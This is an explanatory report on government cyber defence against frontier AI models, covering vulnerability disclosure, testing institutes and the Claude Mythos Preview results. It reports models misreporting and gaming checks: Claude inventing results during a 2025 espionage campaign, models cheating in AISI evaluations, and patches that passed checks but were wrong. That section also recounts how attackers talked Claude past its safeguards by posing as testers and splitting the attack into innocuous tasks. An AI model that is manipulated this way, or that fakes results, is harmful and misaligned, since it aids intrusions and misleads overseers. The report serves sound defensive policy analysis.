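# How governments organise cyber defence against frontier AI models: national coordination centres and the risks they handle

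## What national cyber centres do, and why AI models strain them

A national cyber centre is a government body that warns a country of computer attacks and coordinates the response to them. Britain has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the United States has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and India has the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In). For most of their history, these bodies faced human attackers, who needed skill and time to turn a software flaw into a break-in. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, changed that in 2026. Tests in April convinced officials that these models can find such flaws and write the code to exploit them. Governments have since set up new bodies, enlarged old ones and negotiated with AI developers over access to the models. Much of their difficulty has come from limits on what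 a cyber centre is allowed to do.

### Advice and orders

The NCSC, a fair example of a national cyber centre, was founded in 2016 and belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It says it publishes guidance, provides security tools and helps victims of attacks restore their systems. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary of the centre's 2026 report, gives the year's total as 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant. An early-warning service also sent organisations more than 50 million notices of security events on their networks.

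In a major attack, the centre's main contribution is to connect people who each have part of the information. The victim knows its own network, GCHQ may know who the attacker is and who else is at risk, and the police want evidence. A 2018 NCSC brochure for victims describes how the centre manages the flow of information among them and, with the victim's permission, works with private response firms it has vetted.

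In the same brochure, the NCSC states, "We are not a regulator." It gives advice, and its statutory powers do not let it pass on a victim's information for regulatory purposes. This is useful because a company that feared a fine would hesitate to call for help. Separate regulators enforce the rules, and the NCSC gives them warnings and technical support, according to guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

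The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would give a minister the power to issue orders in an emergency. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* describes how the Secretary of State could tell operators in sectors such as drinking water, energy and health to act against a live or imminent threat to national security. The government's *Power to direct regulators* describes a matching power over the regulators. The House of Commons was still considering amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

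CISA, by contrast, can issue its own orders, called binding operational directives, which bind only civilian federal agencies. Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, ranks flaws by whether the affected machine is open to the public internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that is bad on all four counts (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

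For a private power company, the same document is only advice. Contracts do extend the order to some companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. But even a binding order may lack force. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA's earlier directive on the subject set deadlines but did not penalise agencies that missed them.

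India divides the work among more bodies. *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025* (Bharadwaj, 2025) describes an April 2022 direction that requires organisations to report incidents to CERT-In within six hours of detecting them. CERT-In can therefore demand information, but it has no power to investigate or enforce. A separate centre protects critical infrastructure, the telecoms department sets rules for telecoms companies, and a body under the home ministry handles cybercrime. Ministries had fought over these responsibilities, and in September 2024 the government put the National Security Council Secretariat in charge of overall coordination.

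A centre that can only advise depends on people wanting what it offers, and they may stop wanting it. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that participation in an American scheme for automatically sharing signs of attack between companies and government fell 65 percent from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. The group opposes central clearinghouses for flaws and uses the figures to argue against them. The figures at least support the narrower point that legal protection alone does not make organisations share.

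### The life of one software flaw

In a hypothetical case, hospitals use a program to send one another X-ray images. On day 0, a security researcher notices that when the patient's name in a file is too long, the program misreads the file and runs the text after the name as a command. This flaw is a vulnerability, and because the program's maker has no fix for it yet, it is also a zero-day.

She writes privately to the maker on day 1, and the two agree on a date for going public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If she published at once, attackers would know how to exploit the flaw before any hospital had a fix. The date matters because a maker under no deadline can leave a flaw open for years.

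On day 10 the maker confirms the flaw and obtains a CVE number, which lets a hospital's scanning software, the maker's notice and a cyber centre's warning all refer to the same flaw. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that dates from 1999. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains it with US government funding, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CISA (2025) counted more than 460 other organisations that may assign numbers.

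On day 60 the maker releases a patch and the CVE record becomes public. Anyone can now compare the old and new versions of the program, see that the new one checks the length of the name, and work out why. By day 63 an attacker has done this and built a working exploit.

One hospital installed the patch on day 61, so the exploit does not work there. Another waits until day 90, because its engineers must first check that the update does not disrupt the X-ray machines, so it is exposed for 27 days. A third runs the program on an old computer for which the maker no longer issues updates, so it remains exposed indefinitely.

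Systems are therefore in danger from when a working exploit exists until the patch is installed, and this period can begin before there is a patch. If a criminal had found the flaw on day 30 and kept quiet, all three hospitals would have been open to attack from that day, and the maker's work would not have begun to help them until day 60.

Real cases can move faster. In November 2026 attackers began to exploit a flaw in OpenSSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers. The flaw made the program accept any sufficiently long password on some systems. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 9 November and gave federal agencies three days to address it. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), citing the security firm VulnCheck, reports that somebody tried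 to exploit new flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in a public database. The controller's maker had stopped issuing patches in March, so its owners are in the position of the third hospital.

VulnCheck's broader figures are less dramatic. The median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers use only about 1.4 percent of published flaws, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones.

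### Records already under strain

Two weak points in this process were visible before 2026, and the first was funding. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract was about to lapse and that new flaws would get no entry after 16 April, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last minute, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that a member of the programme's board later said the dispute had caught the board unaware. It also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own database a month after the dispute because European governments no longer wanted to rely on one American contract.

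The funding scare had eased by the time frontier models became a public worry, but the dependence on a single government remained. In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online article that longform.social (2026) reposted.

The other weak point was the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. A bare CVE record may give little more than a number and a description. NIST's analysts "enrich" it with a severity score and a list of affected products, which many organisations rely on to decide what to patch first. The analysts fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. NIST (2026) attributes the backlog to a 263 percent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but the catalogue grew by about 48,000.

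On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every reported software flaw. It now enriches those it judges most critical, lists the rest as lowest priority, and has set aside its backlog, which NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) puts at about 29,000 entries. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST based the decision on submissions up to the end of March, before the year's steepest growth.

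### What a general-purpose model changes

A frontier model can do much of the skilled work in the hospital example, for defenders or attackers. The maker can run a model over its own code and remove the flaw before release. The attacker can give a model the old and new versions of the program and ask what changed, which shortens the three days between patch and exploit. The second hospital gets no comparable speedup, because its engineers still have to test the update and find an hour when the X-ray department can do without its computers. CISA issued its June directive partly because of this worry, and warned in the announcement that AI may narrow the time defenders have between a patch and an attack.

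AI models also weaken private disclosure, because a researcher's silence protects hospitals only while nobody else finds the same flaw. Hackaday quotes the OpenSSH developers, who have seen several cases in which one researcher found a bug with AI and another then found it independently. They have decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If two honest researchers can find the same flaw within weeks, a criminal with a similar model may find it too.

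Models also need no special training in hacking to gain this ability. Learning to write and correct code teaches a model most of what it needs to find mistakes in code. Governments therefore cannot simply license or ban a separate hacking model, because the same model drafts emails and repairs spreadsheets. Having models refuse dangerous requests only partly solves the problem, because companies testing their own defences make much the same requests as attackers.

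Private ownership of AI models also strains national centres. A company trains the model, decides who may use it, and sees the logs of what users do. CISA's directives do not bind that company. A British or Indian centre faces a further obstacle, because it may need consent from the developer's government as well as the developer. This is a practical matter for US allies because the US put export controls on two of the AI company Anthropic's models in June 2026.

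### Misuse, too many flaws, and agents

Three separate risks follow, and they call for different things from a cyber centre.

Misuse by people is the most familiar risk. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service uses a model to attack faster, or to attempt attacks previously beyond its skill. Centres already know how to warn of such attackers and help their victims, but the faster pace is a new problem. By November, the sharp rise in newly found flaws had not led to a similar rise in attacks. NDTV reports that CISA had confirmed 283 flaws in use by attackers so far that year, compared with 245 in all of 2025, and that evidence of attacks often surfaces months later. According to techUK's summary, the NCSC finds that most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and deceived staff.

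The second risk can arise without an attacker, because people using models, most of them with good intentions, find more flaws than makers can fix and users can patch. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. It is uncertain how much of the rise is due to AI. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of it to AI, while Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, notes that more organisations may now issue CVE numbers. NDTV cites a VulnCheck count of only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, but that is probably too low because finders need not declare their tools.

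The people who must fix software flaws face a heavy load. Hackaday reports that Microsoft's November update fixed nearly 1,100 flaws, compared with about 100 in a typical month of 2025. According to Clubic, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free data-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports were swamping his team. A cyber centre can help people choose what to fix first. In September CISA also published a plan for more accurate CVE records, but IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) quotes Cian Heasley, a security consultant, as saying that a cleaner feed "doesn't make anyone's patching backlog smaller".

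The remaining risk comes from the developers' own AI agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps on computers with little or no human direction. An agent that its developer is testing or using for in-house work can break into somebody else's system without anyone at the company intending it. Incident response is poorly suited to such cases because there may be no criminal for the police to pursue, and the best evidence is in the logs of the company responsible, which may not want publicity. On 12 October 2026 the British government announced that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, its model-testing body, were considering how to respond to such incidents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The government also said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, which a victim may never notice.

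## 2023 to early 2026: the first testing bodies and the first warnings

Before April 2026, officials mostly expected AI to make existing attackers quicker at familiar tasks, such as writing convincing emails and sorting stolen files. They expected the harder work of finding new flaws and building exploits to remain with skilled people for some years. That expectation no longer holds, but it shaped how governments responded. They set up institutes to test models, left the cyber centres' jobs much as they were, and relied on AI companies to come forward.

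### What the NCSC expected

Britain's NCSC published two forecasts, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). In both it used a scale of probability terms shared by British intelligence analysts. "Almost certain" means 95 percent or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "unlikely" 25 to 35, and "remote chance" 5 or less.

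| Subject | January 2024, for the next two years | May 2025, up to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks overall | Almost certainly more numerous and more damaging | Almost certainly more frequent and more intense |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | AI likely to help, but highly likely to help only attackers who are already capable | Highly likely to be the most significant use of AI in hacking |
| Who gets the advanced uses | Highly likely only groups with good data, expertise and money | Only highly capable states get the full benefit in the near term; AI tools highly likely to spread to more attackers |
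| Advanced attacks with no human involved | No forecast | Unlikely |
| Defenders | Some benefit, of uncertain size | Almost certainly a divide between systems that keep pace and many that do not |

In 2024 the centre also rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. It expected AI to help most with deceiving people, with novices gaining the most. For lateral movement (spreading through a network after the first break-in), it expected minimal help for states and organised criminals and none for novices. It thought an AI model could write malware that evaded security filters only if it was trained on good exploits, and it saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of them. The assessment assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the centre said one could change the outlook for zero-days.

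By May 2025 the centre's forecast focused on exploit-writing. The centre wrote that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. VulnCheck's median for 2025 was much longer, at 120 days, though a median over all exploited flaws can hide the few that attackers exploit immediately. The centre also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

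Its expectation that attackers would mostly improve on old methods has proved fairly accurate, judging by its own 2026 findings on how most attacks succeed. Its view of data and expertise has proved the least accurate, because the models that alarmed officials in 2026 were general-purpose products that attackers could use without having the means to build their own.

### Testing by invitation

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test whether models could help criminals, including cybercriminals, and weapons makers, how they might harm society, whether their safeguards worked, and whether people might lose control of them. It was not a regulator, would not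 certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

The AI Safety Institute grew quickly and reported having two dozen researchers in February 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced the institute's first published results, which covered hacking among other subjects. The models the institute tested were already available to the public, although it had hoped to see new ones earlier.

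The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) reported that three of the four major developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it requested, and called for statutory powers. A House of Commons committee also found that the AI Safety Institute could not access some developers' models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to identify any company that had refused access.

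At a summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to publish risk assessments and to disclose whether government institutes had taken part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the key safety information, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), and 60 British lawmakers signed a letter of protest that August. The British institute had no power to demand the model, and TIME found, in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, that the institute had not received it before release.

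Google provided early access to Gemini 3, according to a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in January 2026 that the government gave no "running commentary" on models under test. Outsiders therefore could not tell which companies had cooperated.

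The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, with a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office.

The American institute went through a similar change. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) traces the institute, which sat inside NIST, to President Biden's executive order on AI and dates its launch to February 2024. That August, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With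 U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that the agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding.

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, but much of the testing work continued. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking, biological attack and chemical weapons. It would also check foreign models for backdoors and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

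There is a reasonable case for voluntary testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. No statute compelled Anthropic to provide it. But the developer, or its government, can withdraw such access.

### DARPA's competition

Meanwhile, the US government was funding a test of whether AI could defend software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that would find flaws in widely used open-source software and patch them without human intervention. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final.

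Seven of 42 teams reached that final, in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real programs. They based most of the flaws on old bugs but wrote them afresh so that they could not have appeared in the models' training data. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. A system earned points for an input that proved a flaw existed, for example by crashing the program, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working.

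According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70, so some accounts give lower percentages. The teams' systems also found 18 real, unplanted flaws, and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

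DARPA's best-known figure, about $152 per task, is easy to misread because it covers more than patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one scoring success, which can be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, but this overstates the cost of a single patch because seven teams were duplicating one another's work. Both figures are low compared with the cost of expert labour.

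Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the teams' code and the competition's records to see how much the AI contributed. They ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The teams found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit the models for most of that gain. Many of those 22 could be triggered only by inputs that random changes rarely produce, such as a correctly structured PDF or text in a particular encoding. Zhang and colleagues also count 25 real flaws, while DARPA counts 18.

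Patching went less well than the headline suggests. In a separate laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a proof of each flaw and asked for a fix. It produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of them. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. Among the finalists, nearly 84 percent of the winning team's patches were correct, compared with under a quarter of another team's. Reliability mattered as much as cleverness, because the systems that came second and third stopped working partway through.

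The competition gave officials good evidence that machines could find flaws cheaply in code of this kind, and weaker evidence that anyone could safely install the resulting patches without checking them. It gave them little evidence about whether machines could carry out attacks, because taking over a network requires much more than crashing a program.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

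In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which blamed a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

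The attackers chose each target. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm testing its client's defences, and split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the data it found by intelligence value, and a person decided what to take. In one example, finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of the human operator's.

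Anthropic put the model's share of the hands-on work at 80 to 90 percent, and its shorter public summary estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. This is technically consistent with the NCSC's forecast from that May that skilled people would have to stay involved, but their involvement had shrunk to a few minutes of approval at each stage. The NCSC's older forecast was less accurate. In it, the agency had expected AI to add almost nothing to attackers' ability to move through a network with stolen passwords, which the model did in this case. The attackers used a commercial model and mostly free, standard security tools, without needing a private stock of malware.

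Claude often overstated its results during the operation and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers soon objected that Anthropic had given them almost nothing to check. Reports of this kind usually list indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own records. Anthropic published none and named no victims. It described the tools only by type and did not set out its evidence for the Chinese connection. It inferred the model's 80 to 90 percent share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, without showing the calculation. Because a model sends requests far faster than a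 person can, counting activity will always make the human share look small, even if human choices decided whether the attack worked. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said "thousands of requests per second" instead of thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The company also had an interest, since it used the same report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. But it admitted that attackers had talked its own product past its safeguards, which it had little obvious reason to invent. It is reasonable to accept that the campaign happened and to treat the degree of autonomy as one company's estimate.

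### Who told whom

Over ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Governments depended on its judgement about what to publish and when.

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the US agency CISA published a voluntary procedure for sharing information about AI security incidents and flaws. The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* is named after the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, and was drawn up after two tabletop exercises in 2024. It contains checklists of what a company should report, explains how to mark information that must not be shared further, and describes what CISA will do with a report.

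The playbook mostly covered attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or stealing data through it. In the Anthropic case, attackers used an intact model against other targets. A company could still report such an attack through the same contacts at CISA, but the playbook did not ask companies to give notice that their next model might be unusually good at hacking.

That kind of notice went, if it went anywhere, to the testing institutes, which had no part in running a country's defences. AISI could measure how well a model found flaws, but warning hospitals and power companies was the NCSC's job. The NCSC and CISA had contacts and experience, but neither was responsible for testing new models before release, and CISA was losing staff. Some links existed on paper. The British government had said that AISI would build on the NCSC's expertise, and the Commerce Department listed Homeland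 Security, CISA's parent department, among the agencies CAISI would work with. But if a test had shown that an unreleased model could find thousands of serious flaws, no official had the job of getting them fixed before the model came out.

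## April 2026: Claude Mythos and what the tests showed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of serious software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan for selected organisations to use the model to repair important software before other developers built something as capable.

AI companies had warned officials about hacking before, but this time Anthropic was turning away customers for its best product. AISI soon published results that supported the company's main claim, and by 15 April the British government was citing AISI's work in an open letter. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk that needed urgent action. It also noted that models had been improving quickly for a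 year, with a marked jump in February. Mythos was alarming partly because nobody expected it to remain the most capable model for long.

### Who got the model, and what they found

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

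Anthropic backed the announcement with examples of flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was 16 years old, in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times. For flaws without a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic had them on the date it gave.

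A progress report published on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the first full count of flaws. The partners had found a total of more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for them at each stage.

| Anthropic's open-source scan, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 23,019 |
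| Those that it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, how many people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixes known to Anthropic among those 530 | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model rated serious were real, and about six in ten were in fact serious. That is a good record for an automated tool, but far fewer than 6,202 serious flaws have been confirmed. The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked, at the maintainers' request, with the model's own rating.

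The last row worried people more. Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of the flaws were still within that period. Some maintainers also fix bugs without telling anyone. But Anthropic conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and several had asked it to send reports more slowly.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors mostly missing from the original group. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic would not name the newcomers. A national cyber centre therefore could not tell from public sources which of its country's utilities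 had the model.

The backlog has not cleared with time. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, and 3,225 had gone out without an outside check, so some of those will be false alarms. Checking is also slow. The six security firms that Anthropic pays to review findings had checked 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. Trail of Bits, a security firm with its own AI bug-finding project, has a somewhat better but still low rate, with 466 fixes accepted for 2,036 reported bugs.

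### How AISI tested it

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task that AISI gave the model. One was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades these exercises at four levels. No model had completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level exercises.

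Each exercise tests one skill, but a real intruder has to string dozens of actions together. To test this, AISI builds attack ranges, which are imitation networks with a deliberate route from a point of entry to complete control. The one it uses most, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. It has roughly 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to CAISI (2026). AISI divides the route into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to take it over. It works alone until it succeeds or uses up its allowance of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Counting steps as well as completed attacks lets AISI compare models that never reach the end.

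| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May | 3 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, a Chinese company) | July | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 8 | – |

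The table has two Mythos rows because AISI tested an early snapshot and then a stronger one, which explains some of the public confusion about the model. The stronger version was the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The early snapshot got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones, so its failure showed little about its skill with machinery.

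The range has no security team to detect and remove an intruder, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals, councils and small suppliers run weakly defended networks.

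### What doubles every four months

The open letter of 15 April reported AISI's finding that cyber abilities were doubling about every four months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a more exact figure of 4.7 months, estimated in February, before the institute had tested Mythos.

The quantity that doubles is the length of task a model can finish. AISI gives each of its self-contained exercises a time that a human expert would need. It timed experts on a little over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It then runs a model on all the exercises and works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time, which it calls the time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model of 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes. Finally it takes the best model at each date and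 fits an exponential curve through their horizons:

horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t* / *d*)

Here *d* is the doubling time. A starting value of 16 minutes grows to about 45 minutes after a year if *d* is eight months, and to about 94 minutes if *d* is 4.7 months. Small changes in *d* therefore matter a good deal to anyone budgeting for cyber defence.

The figure could be misleading for several reasons, most of which AISI lists. Its longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer show how long its horizon is. To keep scores comparable, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for each exercise, a fortieth of the allowance on its cyber ranges. Without that cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In July AISI reported that raising such caps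 also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The same month it reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which inflates scores wherever testers miss it.

Other checks support the trend. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR, a non-profit that measures models on a different set of tasks, in software engineering, gets 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend line, though AISI would not say whether they began a faster trend. The doubling seems to describe well how models improved on this kind of exercise from late 2024 to early 2026. Attacks and damage need not double with it, because the exercises, like the ranges, leave out defenders.

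### The sceptics

Soon after the launch, the security firm VulnCheck searched public records for the thousands of flaws Anthropic said it had found. It found 40 CVE entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that named Glasswing. In June VulnCheck complained that Anthropic's new dashboard had shown the same 27 fixed flaws since it appeared nearly three weeks before. The criticism was fair, since Anthropic was asking governments to take its word, but the count was bound to start low because reported flaws stay private during the 90-day period. By November the dashboard listed 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These cover flaws found by all of Anthropic's models.

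A better objection is that companies that suddenly spend a hundred million dollars searching for bugs will find many with almost any decent tool. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to separate the model's skill from the size of the search in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and assessed two abilities separately.

Epoch AI found the evidence clear on writing exploits for known flaws. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with the early Mythos snapshot or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

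The evidence on Mythos's ability to find flaws was mixed. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from extra spending. The start-up AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in an entire operating system, so this result weakens Anthropic's case but does not refute it. The results from curl are stronger evidence against Mythos. Curl's maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg saw no sign that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools.

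Epoch AI concluded that earlier models could already find many of these flaws, but that Mythos raised fewer false alarms, judged severity better and could prove that a flaw mattered by exploiting it. AISI's ranges also mostly test exploitation, since the model has to break in at each step, not just list weaknesses. The sceptics were right that models could find flaws before April, but that is little reassurance to cyber centres, because it implies that cheaper and less restricted models can find them too.

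### The models of autumn 2026

The April scores are out of date. In joint CAISI and AISI tests of Kimi K3, with results updated on 12 August, the strongest US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April. CAISI noted that completing all the steps was no longer rare. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can produce working exploits for 41 known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser, the same US models gained full control in an average of 20 cases.

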